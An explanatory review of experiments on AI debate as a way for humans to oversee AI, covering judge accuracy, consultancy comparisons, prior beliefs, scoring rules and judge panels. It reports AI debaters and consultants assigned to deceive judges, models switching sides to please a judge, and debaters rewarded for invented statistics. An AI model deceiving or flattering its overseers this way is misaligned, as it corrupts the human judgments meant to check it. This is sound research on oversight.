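The advantage of ten percentage points comes from 154 debates and 96 consultancies and narrowly meets the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.04). That calculation treats every session as independent, although many shared a story, a question or a judge. The researchers also introduced consultancy only in June 2023, four months after they started collecting debates, and the group of participants changed over time. They tried to correct for this afterwards, but differences in practice or talent may still account for part of the gap.

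The difference between the protocols was most striking when the consultant argued for the wrong answer. Dishonest human consultants fooled judges 40% of the time. In a debate, an opponent could expose what such a consultant would have left out, but judges still got some debates wrong. In 46% of those, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence, and in 38% the judge had overlooked a clear argument.

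Michael and colleagues also tried GPT-4 as debater and consultant, and found no clear difference in judges' accuracy between the two protocols. Judges were right in 78% of 87 debates and 80% of 76 consultancies. GPT-4 often repeated itself. About 35% of the material it quoted in debates had already appeared in the same debate, compared with 3% for human debaters.

Khan and colleagues got a better result with AI debaters. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each statement, and a second model picked the one that seemed most likely to persuade a judge. In the main experiment, 21 people gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions and were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies. On a separate set of 24 questions, people who saw neither the arguments nor the story were right 60% of the time, so the answers alone must have given them some clues.

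The judges in this experiment also had a fairly good sense of when they were right. In static debates, they reported at least 75% confidence on 65% of the questions and were right on 94% of those. By contrast, Michael and colleagues found that judges who were at least 95% confident after human debates were right only 88% of the time. A judge's confidence after a debate can therefore be informative, but it may overstate the chance that the judge is right.

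The title of the paper by Khan and colleagues refers mainly to another finding, that model judges became more accurate as the researchers made the debaters more persuasive. This happened because the debaters' skill at arguing for the right answer improved faster than their skill at arguing for the wrong one. More persuasive consultants made the judges less accurate. The researchers also tested two weaker debaters with human judges on 32 other questions, and accuracy was lower than with GPT-4-Turbo as the debater.

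This fits the same pattern, but three models are too few to establish a trend, and a stronger model may find better evidence as well as argue more persuasively. People also reached nearly the same accuracy with the two weaker models, even though model judges had rated one much more persuasive than the other. Khan and colleagues take this as a sign that people and models find different things persuasive.

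### Why did the results change?

The experiments differ in several ways at once, including what the researchers compared debate with.

| Experiment | Rounds | Judge's access to the story | Could the judge ask questions? | Accuracy with debate | Accuracy in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | 1 | 90 seconds | No | 71.7% (half of the questions) | 73.3%, selected passages only |
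| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | 2 | 5 minutes | No | 72.2% | 74.8%, selected passages only |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | 2.7 on average | None | Yes | 84% | 74%, consultancy |
| Khan and colleagues, AI debaters | 3 | None | Only in interactive debates | 88% | 78%, consultancy |

Michael and colleagues suggest that their debates worked better partly because they had no fixed end. The number of rounds alone probably doesn't explain the difference, since their average of 2.7 is not much more than two, and adding a second round made no difference to Parrish and colleagues' judges. It might matter that debaters always had to be ready for another reply. But Khan and colleagues found a benefit with exactly three rounds, so an open end cannot be essential. Their static debates also show that debate can help even when the judge asks no questions.

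Better debaters are another possible explanation. Michael and colleagues found no benefit with GPT-4, while Khan and colleagues found a clear one with the more persuasive GPT-4-Turbo. But in their first trial with human judges, Khan and colleagues had used GPT-4 without selecting the best of several statements. Debate still did better than consultancy, and judges were right in at least 86% of the static debates. Different prompts, different judges or chance may explain why Michael and colleagues saw no benefit. Poor writing does not explain the earlier failures well either, since two readers gave a sample of the arguments and rebuttals from the two-turn experiment an average rating above 7 out of 10.

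Hiding the story is the more plausible cause. Parrish and colleagues' judges could search the text and were often right without any arguments. The judges in the later experiments started close to guessing and had no other information, so debate could improve their accuracy more and they had more reason to read it closely. No experiment has hidden the story from some judges and shown it to others while keeping everything else the same, so the size of this effect is unknown. If it is large, the later results are weak evidence about how debate affects people who can consult the source themselves.

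Quotations may account for much of debate's benefit to judges. In the single-turn experiment, selected passages helped judges, but arguments added nothing. Khan and colleagues found that model judges did better with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together, because the arguments gave the dishonest debater more ways to mislead. Of the human judges they surveyed, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations. Neither Khan's team nor Michael's tested how well people would do with only the quotations from both sides.

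The comparison with consultancy cannot settle this, because a consultant selects evidence for one answer only. Michael and colleagues found that debaters revealed less of the story than consultants did (3.5% against 5.8% on average) but led judges to the right answer more often. They think debaters need less evidence because a claim becomes more credible when an informed opponent fails to refute it. A few quotations from each side may also help a judge more than many from one side. Arnesen and colleagues' results suggest this, since their model judge did nearly as well after reading two consultants who never answered each other as after reading a debate.

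The positive and negative results are therefore compatible. Parrish and colleagues asked whether arguments help people who already have the text and some relevant passages. Michael and colleagues, and later Khan and colleagues, asked whether two opposing experts are better than one who may be lying.

### When the wrong side argues badly

Hiding a story from the judge gives the debaters more information than the judge, but not more skill. Researchers at New York University tried to test a difference in skill by asking people who could not program to judge debates about computer code. The judge saw a short function, an input and two possible outputs, and had to decide which output was correct. The judge could use a search engine. In each of two pilots, five people judged ten debates and ten consultancies.

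The researchers abandoned the project because the AI models were not convincing enough when they argued for wrong answers. In one example, a function counted how many sentences in a text began with the word "I" followed by a space. For the text "Hello world", the right answer was 0. A consultant assigned to argue for the answer 1 claimed that the text met the condition in an abstract, metaphorical sense, but the judge was not fooled. For the second pilot, the researchers chose harder problems and a different model, Claude 3 Opus, which refused to help whenever the instructions hinted at lying, so they had to remove those instructions. They also gave the dishonest side a doctored step-by-step record of what the code did, but it still made obvious mistakes, such as claiming that 14 is less than 5. The honest side also made mistakes on the harder problems.

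Judges did so well in consultancy that the pilots could not show whether debate protects them from a skilled liar. The researchers did not count this as evidence against debate. A better liar might still have fooled the judges. They visited fewer than one website per session on average, and one of them believed a consultant because it kept giving the same evidence however the questions were worded. That consultant's answer happened to be right, but a consistent liar would have made the same impression.

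Similar weaknesses affected the debates about stories. When GPT-4 was the consultant in Michael and colleagues' experiment, judges were right 87% of the time if it argued for the wrong answer and only 74% if it argued for the right one. Judges could spot a badly told lie, but they always had some doubt about an honest consultant. Khan and colleagues found that their models often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer. Some of judges' accuracy with AI debaters may therefore come from training that made the models bad at lying, and developers cannot rely on that weakness in a system that has learned to win.

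The 2018 proposal lets debaters choose their own answers, so neither has to lie. But Carro and colleagues found that models do not necessarily choose what they believe. They asked each model about 300 dilemmas and questions of opinion five times, repeated the questions in different words, and kept the 145 on which every model's answers were consistent. They then described a judge whose outlook conflicted with the model's own answer and let the model choose a side. The models often switched to the side the judge seemed likely to favour, but seldom switched when given no description of the judge.

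The judge in the actual debates played no such character. Debaters won more often when they argued for their own view than when they argued against it, and Carro and colleagues take this as support for the claim that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. But when another model, GPT-5-chat, compared individual arguments by the same debater, it tended to rate those against the debater's own view as clearer and more relevant. They suggest that arguing for something one does not believe may take more elaborate reasoning, as lying does for people.

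Those better-rated arguments may have lost for a simpler reason. On any given question, the judge chose the same answer in about 85% of the debates, no matter which models were arguing or which side they took. If the judge and the debaters tended to share views, debaters would win more often when defending their own view, even if they argued no better.

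## Judges who already hold a belief

In the experiments with hidden stories, judges had little reason to favour either answer before the debate began. People who judge debates about vaccines or new technologies often already have a view, and it may be wrong. Two experiments tested whether debate still helps such judges. Rahman and colleagues recruited people with opposing views on COVID-19. Carro and colleagues, in their 2026 experiment, asked about technologies that most people know little about.

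### What a belief does to a verdict

A judge can start with a belief and still judge well. Suppose the judge is 90% sure of one answer, which is odds of 9 to 1. To bring that judge down to 50%, the debate has to supply evidence that is nine times as likely to appear if the other answer is true than if the first is true. Much weaker evidence would sway a judge with no opinion. A correct belief therefore gives the judge some protection against a clever liar. If the belief is false, the honest debater has to win the argument by a wide margin to change the judge's mind.

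One belief can also affect many verdicts. A judge who thinks masks don't work will lean the same way on dozens of claims about masks, so the mistakes don't average out as careless ones do. People tend to favour information that supports what they already think (confirmation bias), so a debate may change their minds less than its arguments justify. Developers cannot retrain a person, so the debate has to work despite the belief.

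It is hard to predict which claims a belief will affect. Rahman and colleagues give the example of people who rightly think that masks protect against COVID-19. These people may misjudge the true claim that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones, because it might sound to them like an attack on masks.

### Counting changes of mind

Both experiments asked judges for a verdict and a confidence from 0 to 100 before they saw any arguments, and again afterwards. The first verdict serves the same purpose as direct answering, except that it comes from the same person. It also lets the researchers count belief reversals, in which a judge switches from one answer to the other. A reversal is helpful if the judge moves to the right answer and harmful if the judge moves to the wrong one. The change in accuracy is

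(helpful reversals − harmful reversals) / number of sessions.

Accuracy can stay nearly the same even when many judges change their verdicts. In Carro and colleagues' consultancies, 34 of 80 judges changed theirs. Sixteen switched to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one, so the number of correct verdicts fell by only two.

Judges who state an answer before the debate may feel obliged to defend it, so the experiments may understate how far a debate would move someone who had not been asked beforehand.

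### Debates about COVID-19

Rahman and colleagues surveyed 650 people in the United States and selected 68 as judges. Half held mainstream scientific views, and the other half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks were ineffective. The judges assessed 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific articles, such as whether men often have higher antibody levels than women after exposure to the virus.

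The debaters and consultants were copies of GPT-4o. The researchers gave them reliable sources supporting the true version of each claim and misinformation supporting the false one, and instructed them to put winning ahead of complete honesty. Each session had three rounds, and the judge wrote a question or comment in every round. Judges could read what the AI systems cited but not the scientific articles behind the claims. After the researchers removed incomplete and hurried work, 448 debates and 448 consultancies remained.

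| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy | Debate's lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | 10 points |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 points |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 points |

Debate's lead over consultancy among sceptics was not statistically significant (p = 0.2). Rahman and colleagues report that debate's benefit was largest for people with mainstream views, but they are measuring that benefit relative to consultancy. Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups, while consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics more accurate. However, a separate test of whether debate's lead differed between the groups was inconclusive (p = 0.13).

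Mainstream judges seem to have trusted the consultant more than the sceptics did. When it argued for the wrong answer, mainstream judges ended up agreeing with it in 71% of sessions, compared with 53% for sceptics. Both groups accepted more than 80% of the correct answers that the consultant defended. People who distrust official advice on vaccines may also distrust an AI adviser, which would help them when the adviser is wrong.

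The two groups' first verdicts were about equally accurate, so sceptics were no more likely to start out wrong on these claims. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence than its recruitment suggests about whether debate can correct false beliefs. Judges' responses to a consultant are a better measure of how much their opinions mattered. They ended up on the consultant's side in 86% of sessions when it agreed with their first verdict and in 60% when it disagreed. Rahman and colleagues write that disagreement frequently triggered resistance, but by this count judges gave way in most of those sessions.

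Mainstream judges did better with debate than with consultancy because they abandoned a right answer less often, in 8.6% of debates compared with 22.9% of consultancies. They switched from a wrong answer to the right one equally often in both, at about 15%. The sceptics' reversals did not differ significantly between the two protocols.

The comparison with consultancy has a weakness that the significance tests don't account for. All 68 judges did the consultancies first. The researchers then chose 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well, and by then these judges had also had more practice. Their first verdicts in the debates were only slightly more accurate than those in the consultancies, so they probably did not know much more about COVID-19, but they may have been better at weighing arguments. The seven-point gain over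 the judges' own first verdicts does not depend on this comparison, though it was measured in the same selected group.

Rahman and colleagues added claims about climate change to the human experiment in the version of their paper for NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference. They report that debate outperformed consultancy by 4–10% across the two topics. The lead on COVID-19 claims was ten points, so the lead on climate claims was presumably closer to four.

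### Confidence that nobody contradicts

A judge can also gain or lose by becoming more or less sure of the same verdict. The Brier score measures this. For each verdict, the researcher takes the judge's confidence as a number c between 0 and 1, and sets o to 1 if the verdict was right and 0 if it was wrong. The score is the average of

(c − o)²,

so lower is better. A judge who is 80% confident scores 0.04 when right and 0.64 when wrong. Somebody who always reports 50% scores 0.25.

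In the COVID-19 experiment, debate improved the judges' average score from 0.272 to 0.231 (lower is better). Consultancy worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335, which is worse than judges would have scored by answering 50% every time. Judges were overconfident after both, especially when they reported more than 80% confidence.

The comparison with 0.25 needs some caution, because some judges gave a confidence below 40% in the answer they had just chosen. With only two answers, this would mean they thought the other one more likely. They probably used the scale to show how strongly they felt, with 0 meaning a pure guess. A judge who guesses and reports 0 scores 0.5 on average, and so looks worse than one who guesses and reports 50%. This affects the scores before and after both protocols, so the fact that the scores changed in opposite directions under the two protocols is more informative than the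 scores themselves.

Carro and colleagues found a similar pattern. After consultancy, in which the consultant argued for a false answer about half of the time, people's average confidence rose from 57.4% to 73.4%, but slightly fewer of them were right than before. After debate, average confidence rose from 58.2% to 67.9%, and accuracy rose too.

### One debate per person

Carro and colleagues avoided the problem of practised judges by giving each participant a single session. They ran five experiments, some of which used groups of judges, with 507 people in total. Three had one judge per session: 92 people judged a debate and then answered the same question again, 80 consulted a single AI system, and 89 judged a debate and then answered a related question.

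The researchers chose ten scientific and technological topics, such as supersonic aircraft and quantum computers, and wrote one pair of general statements and ten pairs of specific statements about each. For supersonic aircraft, the true general statement was that such aircraft exist, and the false statement was that nobody has managed to build a reliable one. One specific pair was about American policy in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, which held back an existing market, and the false statement was that it paid for exploratory research and concluded that such flights were not viable.

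Someone who thinks that supersonic aircraft never worked will naturally prefer the second version. The researchers asked participants about the general statements first and aimed to include roughly equal numbers of people with true and false beliefs. They chose obscure topics so that these beliefs would be weaker than people's views on COVID-19. About 67% of participants' first answers to the specific questions matched their general beliefs. About half would have matched if the two were unrelated.

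Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters and the consultant. It had no source that the judges lacked, so its advantage was its existing knowledge and its skill at arguing. The debaters wrote simultaneously, with three turns each and at most 100 words per turn. Each had to stick to its assigned general statement throughout, which stopped the two from drifting towards the same position in different words. Participants judging a debate read it once it was finished, whereas those in the consultancies could question the consultant.

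Debate raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a significant change after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.028). In consultancy, accuracy fell from 51.25% to 48.75%. Most of debate's gain came from judges with false general beliefs, whose accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4%. Among those with true general beliefs, it rose from 61.7% to 70.2%. Neither group's gain was significant on its own.

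### Does 57.6% beat a coin toss?

The percentages correspond to 38 correct verdicts out of 92 before the debate and 53 afterwards. If all 92 judges had tossed a coin, the number of correct verdicts would be at least as far from 46 as 53 is about 18% of the time. The final accuracy is therefore not significantly different from 50%. Researchers would need about 340 judges to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true accuracy of 57.6% from a coin toss.

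The final verdicts don't clearly differ in accuracy from those after consultancy either. Judges were right after 53 of 92 debates and 39 of 80 consultancies, a difference of about nine percentage points. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.3, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference is roughly −6 to +24 points.

The debate group gained 16.3 points while the consultancy group lost 2.5, which makes debate look better. Without a correction for multiple tests, this difference would be statistically significant (p ≈ 0.03). But the consultancy group started ten points higher, which left it less room to improve. It started higher partly because 60% of its members held the true general belief, compared with 51% of the debate group. Its members also earned less, an average of £11.48 an hour compared with £16.93, which may have affected how hard they tried.

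The judges' initial accuracy was low because of the study's design. About half of the judges began with a false general belief that pointed to the wrong specific answer, and 80% of them chose that answer. True beliefs pointed to the right answer less reliably, and only 62% of the judges who held them chose it. Overall initial accuracy was therefore below 50%. Choosing final answers by coin toss would have raised accuracy by 8.7 points on average, more than half of the gain that Carro and colleagues measured.

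However, the judges abandoned only four of their 38 right answers and corrected 19 of their 54 wrong ones. If they had been tossing coins, they would have abandoned about 19 of the right answers. If the arguments had persuaded the 23 people who changed their minds regardless of who was right, about 13 or 14 would have moved to the right answer, because more people had started out wrong, and accuracy would have risen by about four points instead of 16. A split as uneven as 19 to four would be unusual under that assumption (p ≈ 0.01).

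The debates therefore gave people information that helped them tell true statements from false ones. It corrected about a third of the wrong verdicts, but the experiment does not show that the final verdicts are reliable enough to act on, or even better than chance.

### Would a correction spread?

If a debate corrects someone's general belief, it should also help them with related questions. In the third experiment, 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different question on the same topic. For example, a person who read about American policy in the 1970s might then be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight.

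Participants got 45 of 89 questions right (50.6%) before the debate and 52 of 89 related questions right (58.4%) afterwards. The later figure was not significantly above chance (confidence interval 49% to 67%). Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit carried over to related questions, because final accuracy was almost the same whether people answered the original question again or a related one. But neither final figure was clearly better than chance, so their similarity is weak evidence for this. The true difference between them could be as large as about 15 points in either direction.

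Even a clear improvement would have been hard to interpret. Debaters had to defend a general statement as well as a specific one, so they often had reason to mention facts relevant to other questions. In one debate about the 1970s policy, the honest debater pointed out that Concorde, a British-French supersonic passenger jet, entered commercial service in 1976. Someone who remembered this could answer the question about the accident without revising any broader belief.

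### Fewer right answers lost

The two experiments used different topics, AI models and kinds of judges, but their reversals follow the same pattern. The published percentages imply these counts:

| Experiment and protocol | First verdict right | Changed to wrong | First verdict wrong | Changed to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 283 | 43 (15%) | 165 | 74 (45%) |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 275 | 85 (31%) | 173 | 79 (46%) |
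| Carro and colleagues, debate | 38 | 4 (11%) | 54 | 19 (35%) |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 41 | 18 (44%) | 39 | 16 (41%) |

Judges who were right at the start were much more likely to stay right with debate than with consultancy, but debate corrected no more of the wrong verdicts. This makes sense because one side in a debate always argues for what the judge already thinks, while a judge whose consultant argues for the wrong answer hears nobody defend the right one. In the COVID-19 experiment, only 49% of the judges who started out right and had such a consultant kept their answer.

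Debate also makes judges less likely to give up a false belief. Judges who started out wrong changed sides in 75% of sessions when a consultant argued for the truth, but in only 45% of debates, where they also heard a case for the error. Consultancy corrected as many mistakes as debate overall only because consultants arguing for the right answer were so persuasive. Its results would improve if consultants argued for the right answer more than half of the time.

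Firmly held mistakes were harder to correct. In the COVID-19 debates, judges who were wrong but less than 40% confident changed to the right answer 61.5% of the time, compared with 33.3% for those who were wrong and at least 70% confident. With consultancy, judges in the more confident group corrected their mistakes 41.9% of the time, but the difference from debate was not significant. Carro and colleagues also found that debate helped less confident judges slightly more, but the difference could have been due to chance.

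The two experiments suggest that debate can, on average, move judges with prior beliefs towards the truth. They also suggest that judges are less likely to abandon a correct answer after a debate than after hearing a single adviser who is wrong half of the time. The evidence for the first finding is stronger, because in both experiments judges switched from wrong to right answers after debate more often than from right to wrong. The second finding relies on comparisons between groups that also differed in practice, selection, pay or starting beliefs.

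Debate may make judges more accurate without making their verdicts useful as a training reward. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, the people who held a false general belief became more accurate after the debate, but were still right on only 20 of 45 questions. The group was too small to show whether their true accuracy was above or below 50%. But if it stayed at 44% over many debates, training on their verdicts would favour false answers.

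## Choosing, instructing and combining judges

Developers cannot retrain people who judge worse than chance, but they can choose other judges, write better instructions, pay for accuracy, or ask several people to judge the same debate. Some measures that help with a single decision do harm when the verdict is used as a training reward.

### Who makes a good judge?

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes debate as an amplifier. It helps judges who can follow both sides reach answers they could not have reached alone, but it makes judges who welcome arguments for a prejudice more prejudiced, because debaters learn to supply such arguments. Irving and Askell therefore suspected, on intuition, that debate works only for judges above some threshold of ability. They warned that the threshold might vary so much between questions that even strong judges would fall below it on many.

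Irving and Askell hoped that researchers could find, train or assemble "superjudges". Their model was the psychologist Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, which found that some amateurs predicted world events better than many professionals. These "superforecasters" stayed ahead for years. Their success came from particular ways of thinking, and they did better with practice and in teams. Even brief training in probability made forecasters in general more accurate a year or two later.

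Forecasts are easier to score than debates because the event either happens or doesn't. Debate is meant for questions without known answers, so researchers would have to test judges on questions with known answers and hope that the ability carries over. Irving and Askell list whether it does as an open question. Expertise often fails to carry over from one field to another, but they think that skill in weighing arguments might. They also suggest comparing a person's verdicts with those of experts or of people who had more time, though researchers would still need questions with known answers to find out whether this identifies good judges.

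A short test is also an unreliable way to select better judges. Suppose that one candidate in ten is right in 70% of debates and the rest are right in 60%. Researchers give everyone 20 debates and keep those who get at least 14 right. About 61% of the better judges pass, but so do 25% of the others, who are so numerous that they make up almost four in five of the people selected. At 11 minutes per debate, the average in the COVID-19 experiment, even this test would take each candidate more than three and a half hours.

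Judging debates also differs from forecasting because debaters trained on a judge's verdicts adapt to the judge, whereas world events don't adapt to the forecaster. Someone who judges untrained debaters well may therefore do worse when judging trained ones.

Experimenters have so far selected judges in simple ways. Carro and colleagues recruited online participants whose first language was English and whose earlier work had a 95% approval rate. They kept 507 of about 690 people after removing those who failed an attention check or finished suspiciously fast. Parrish and colleagues chose the judges for their two-turn experiment by accuracy in a pilot, and Rahman and colleagues favoured people who explained their reasoning well. These experiments don't show how much selection helped, because none had both selected and unselected people judge the same debates.

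*Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, takes up many of the questions from 2019. It treats human supervision as a problem of designing rules under which fallible people produce a good collective result. For example, it asks whether developers should give less weight to verdicts a person is unsure about, or to people who misjudge their own accuracy. It also asks whether giving people more time per verdict is worth getting fewer verdicts, and whether people tend to ignore AI assistance or follow it uncritically.

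*AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, 2026) lists five bottlenecks in human supervision: biased judgement, contested values, limited attention, difficulty reasoning about what would have happened otherwise, and too little expertise to check the work. Selecting judges carefully may reduce bias and inattention, but it cannot provide a judge who knows enough to check a system that surpasses every expert.

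### What should happen to a debater caught lying?

Even an able judge can reward debaters wrongly if given poor instructions. The obvious instruction, to pick the answer that seems most likely to be true, is sensible for someone who needs to make a decision, but it can teach debaters bad habits.

Suppose a judge thinks that an answer is 80% likely to be true. Then the debater defending it invents a statistic, and the opponent exposes the invention. Early in training, debaters may invent things whichever side they are on, say in 60% of debates when they defend the true answer and 70% when they defend the false one. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the answer is true is now

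(0.8 × 0.6) / (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.77.

The judge should still choose that answer, and anyone acting on the verdict would be right to do so. But if the verdict is used as a reward, the debater who invented the statistic gets the reward and the one who caught it gets nothing, so neither learns that honesty or careful checking is rewarded.

Successful training can create a different problem. If debaters choose their own answers and the first to speak nearly always picks the true one, the judge will learn to trust the first speaker. The judge may then dismiss the second speaker's objections, even sound ones, as further attempts to defend a falsehood, which leaves the first speaker with little reason to stay honest. Assigning the sides at random, or hiding who answered first, removes this particular clue.

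Under a stricter instruction, the first debater caught in a falsehood loses. This discourages lying, but it also makes explaining risky. In a dispute over the total of a long list of invoices, where the judge has time to check only one, a debater who gives subtotals and explains them offers the opponent many places to look for a mistake. The debater can avoid this by stating only the total and refusing to say more. The rule is also bad for decision-makers, who in the example above would have to reject an answer that is 77% likely to be true.

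Judges could instead treat every unanswered statement as true and every refuted one as false, much as in competitive debating, but that gives an advantage to whoever speaks last.

Developers could avoid some of these problems by separating the verdict from the penalty. The judge would pick the more likely answer, and a debater would lose part of its reward for each claim its opponent showed to be false. A decision-maker could then use the verdict alone. The penalty would still depend on the judge recognising a genuine refutation, and debaters might learn to make false accusations if these succeeded often enough.

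It is uncertain how much these problems would matter in practice, because nobody has yet trained debaters on human verdicts under several of these rules and compared the results. Debaters that have first learned to imitate human debates, as Arnesen and colleagues' did, don't have to learn to argue well from verdicts alone, so plain honest verdicts might be enough to train them.

Judges also need to understand the question. Irving and Askell describe an informal debate at OpenAI in which two experts argued about whether two classes of computational problem are probably equal. The lay judge misunderstood the question and sided with the liar. The honest expert never noticed this simple misunderstanding, so didn't correct it. In the next debate the judge could ask questions throughout, and everybody who judged it identified the honest expert. Two informal debates can't show how often such misunderstandings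 happen, but the first judge would probably have reached the wrong verdict under any rule about lying.

Judges in the later debate received written instructions that their main goal was to determine who was telling the truth, which is slightly different from determining which answer is true. In the example of the invented statistic, one debater is defending the more likely answer and the other has just been honest about the evidence, so a judge could reasonably name either.

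### Paying judges to say how sure they are

A payment scheme can reward judges for reporting their confidence honestly or for exaggerating it. A scoring rule is called proper if judges get the best score on average by reporting the probability they actually believe. The logarithmic rule that Michael and colleagues used is proper. It gives a score of log₂(p), where p is the probability the judge gave the correct answer.

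Suppose a judge believes that an answer is 80% likely. If the judge reports 80%, the average score is

0.8 × log₂(0.8) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2) ≈ −0.72.

The table compares this with a simpler scheme that pays the judge p dollars.

| Reported confidence | Average logarithmic score | Average payment of p dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.85 | $0.56 |
| 80% (the judge's belief) | −0.72 | $0.68 |
| 99% | −1.34 | $0.79 |

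The simple scheme rewards exaggeration because it pays the most, on average, to judges who claim to be certain of whichever answer they think is more likely. Under the logarithmic rule, a judge who reports 99% for an answer with an 80% chance of being right loses heavily in the 20% of cases where it is wrong. Both this rule and the Brier score used in the COVID-19 experiment are proper, meaning that judges score best on average by reporting the probabilities they believe.

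Michael and colleagues deduct 0.05 from the judge's score for each extra round. For a judge at 50%, another round is worth this penalty if it is likely to raise their confidence in either answer to at least about 63%, so the penalty discourages only requests that would bring very little new evidence.

Other experiments gave judges weaker reasons to be accurate. Liu and colleagues paid a bonus of only $0.50 for a correct verdict. If careful reading raises a judge's chance of being right from 60% to 70%, the judge earns five cents more on average. Because the bonus depended only on the verdict, it also gave judges no reason to report their confidence honestly. Carro and colleagues paid an average of £10.40 to £19.63 an hour, depending on the experiment. They adjusted the pay partly to get people to turn up on time for group sessions, and some participants received additional bonuses.

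A proper scoring rule rewards people for reporting their confidence honestly, but they can still misjudge how accurate they are. Michael and colleagues' judges were overconfident even though they were scored with a logarithmic rule and received feedback after every debate. The forecasting results suggest that more practice might still help.

When the correct answers are unknown, developers could mix in test questions that look like the others but have known answers, and pay judges for accuracy on those. Paying judges for agreeing with each other is easier, but it rewards them for guessing what most other judges will say, even when most of them are wrong.

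### When three judges are better than one

If one person's verdict is unreliable, developers can take a majority vote. Suppose three people judge a debate independently, each with probability p of being right. All three are right with probability p³. Exactly two are right with probability 3p²(1 − p), since any of the three could be the one who is wrong. The majority is therefore right with probability

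p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = p²(3 − 2p).

In Carro and colleagues' single-judge experiment, judges were right 57.6% of the time after the debate and 41.3% before it. The formula gives these results for panels of equally accurate judges:

| Accuracy of each judge | Majority of 3 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|
| 57.6% | 61% | 94% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 41.3% | 37% | 4% |

Deciding by majority vote improves accuracy when each judge is slightly better than chance and reduces it when each is slightly worse. This follows from Condorcet's jury theorem, which Irving and Askell cite. If people share a mistaken belief, a larger panel is more likely to reach the wrong answer.

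An average can hide this danger because the formula applies to the judges' accuracy on the question at hand. If judges are right 95.2% of the time on half of the questions and 20% on the other half, their average is again 57.6%. A majority of three would be right 99.3% of the time on the easy half and 10.4% on the hard half, or 54.9% overall. Voting would therefore make these judges less accurate, even though they do better than chance on average.

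Judges who read the same transcript are likely to make the same mistakes. If the honest debater fails to quote the passage that would have settled the question, none of them sees it. Using a panel cancels out careless errors but not shared ones, and the same is true of training on many verdicts.

### Votes from people who never met

Carro and colleagues estimated the effect of voting by reanalysing verdicts from three of their experiments. They put 216 people into 72 groups of three, matching people who had read the same debate. The members had never acted as a panel, and they had given these verdicts before any discussion. The researchers calculated each group's decision by simple majority and, separately, by weighting each verdict by the judge's confidence, so that one very confident person could outweigh two hesitant ones.

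The researchers also ran real discussions, described below. For these they counted individual verdicts, because the participants did not have to agree.

| Arrangement | Counted | Right before the debate | Right after the debate | Right after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 72 groups | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
| Confidence-weighted vote | 72 groups | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |
| Discussion among people | 127 people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
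| Discussion with two AI models | 105 people | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

The gains with both kinds of voting were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.028). However, they are differences between the same groups before and after a debate, so they mainly measure the effect of the debate. Of the 216 people, 43 switched to the right answer and 15 to the wrong one, which raised individual accuracy by 13 percentage points. When individual accuracy is near 50%, a majority vote of three people magnifies a change in accuracy by about half. This would turn 13 points into 19.5, close to the 19.4 that the groups gained.

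Comparing groups with individuals after the debate better shows what voting adds. In the three experiments that the groups were drawn from, 190 of 324 people (58.6%) were right after the debate. For judges of that accuracy, the formula predicts that 62.8% of majorities will be right, and 62.5% were. The advantage over a single judge is therefore about four points, though this estimate is rough because the groups included only two thirds of those people.

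The sample is also small. If the groups were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the accuracy of majority voting would run from about 51% to 73%. Grouping the same people differently would have given somewhat different figures. Confidence-weighted voting beat simple majority voting by only two groups in the final count, 47 to 45, which is far too few to show that weighting helps. Carro and colleagues call their results on panels preliminary.

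The groups' accuracy depended heavily on what their members believed at the start. In half of the groups, most members held the true general belief about the topic, and the majority vote after the debate was right in 30 of 36 groups. In the other half, most members held the false belief, and the number of correct majority votes rose from seven to 15 of 36. Weighting votes by confidence added only one more correct vote.

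Developers could try to put people with different beliefs on each panel, but they would need to know which beliefs matter for the question. Choosing judges at random does not guarantee a mixture. If half of the population holds a false belief, half of all three-person panels will have a majority that holds it.

### Talking it over

In the experiment with discussions among people, two to four participants read a debate, gave their verdicts and then met in an online chat. A researcher ran each chat, using prepared neutral prompts to encourage everyone to contribute, and closed it after three to ten minutes. During the discussions, six of the 127 people switched to the right answer and seven to the wrong one. Average confidence nevertheless rose from 65.8% to 71.1%.

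In consultancy, people also became more confident without becoming more accurate. Short discussions may add little once everyone has read the same arguments. The participants had no evidence to share beyond the debate and what they already knew, and the researchers had told them not to look anything up. A panel whose members had read different sources might have had more to discuss.

Each mixed panel had one person and two AI models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. Each model argued for one of the two statements, in up to three turns of at most 50 words, and the person did not know who or what the other participants were. The discussion was closer to a second debate than to a panel of independent judges. Nine of the 105 people switched to the right answer during the discussion and six to the wrong one, so accuracy rose by about three percentage points. Neither this gain nor the gain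 from the earlier debate was statistically significant. Confidence rose from 63.5% to 71.1% after the debate and to 76.1% after the discussion.

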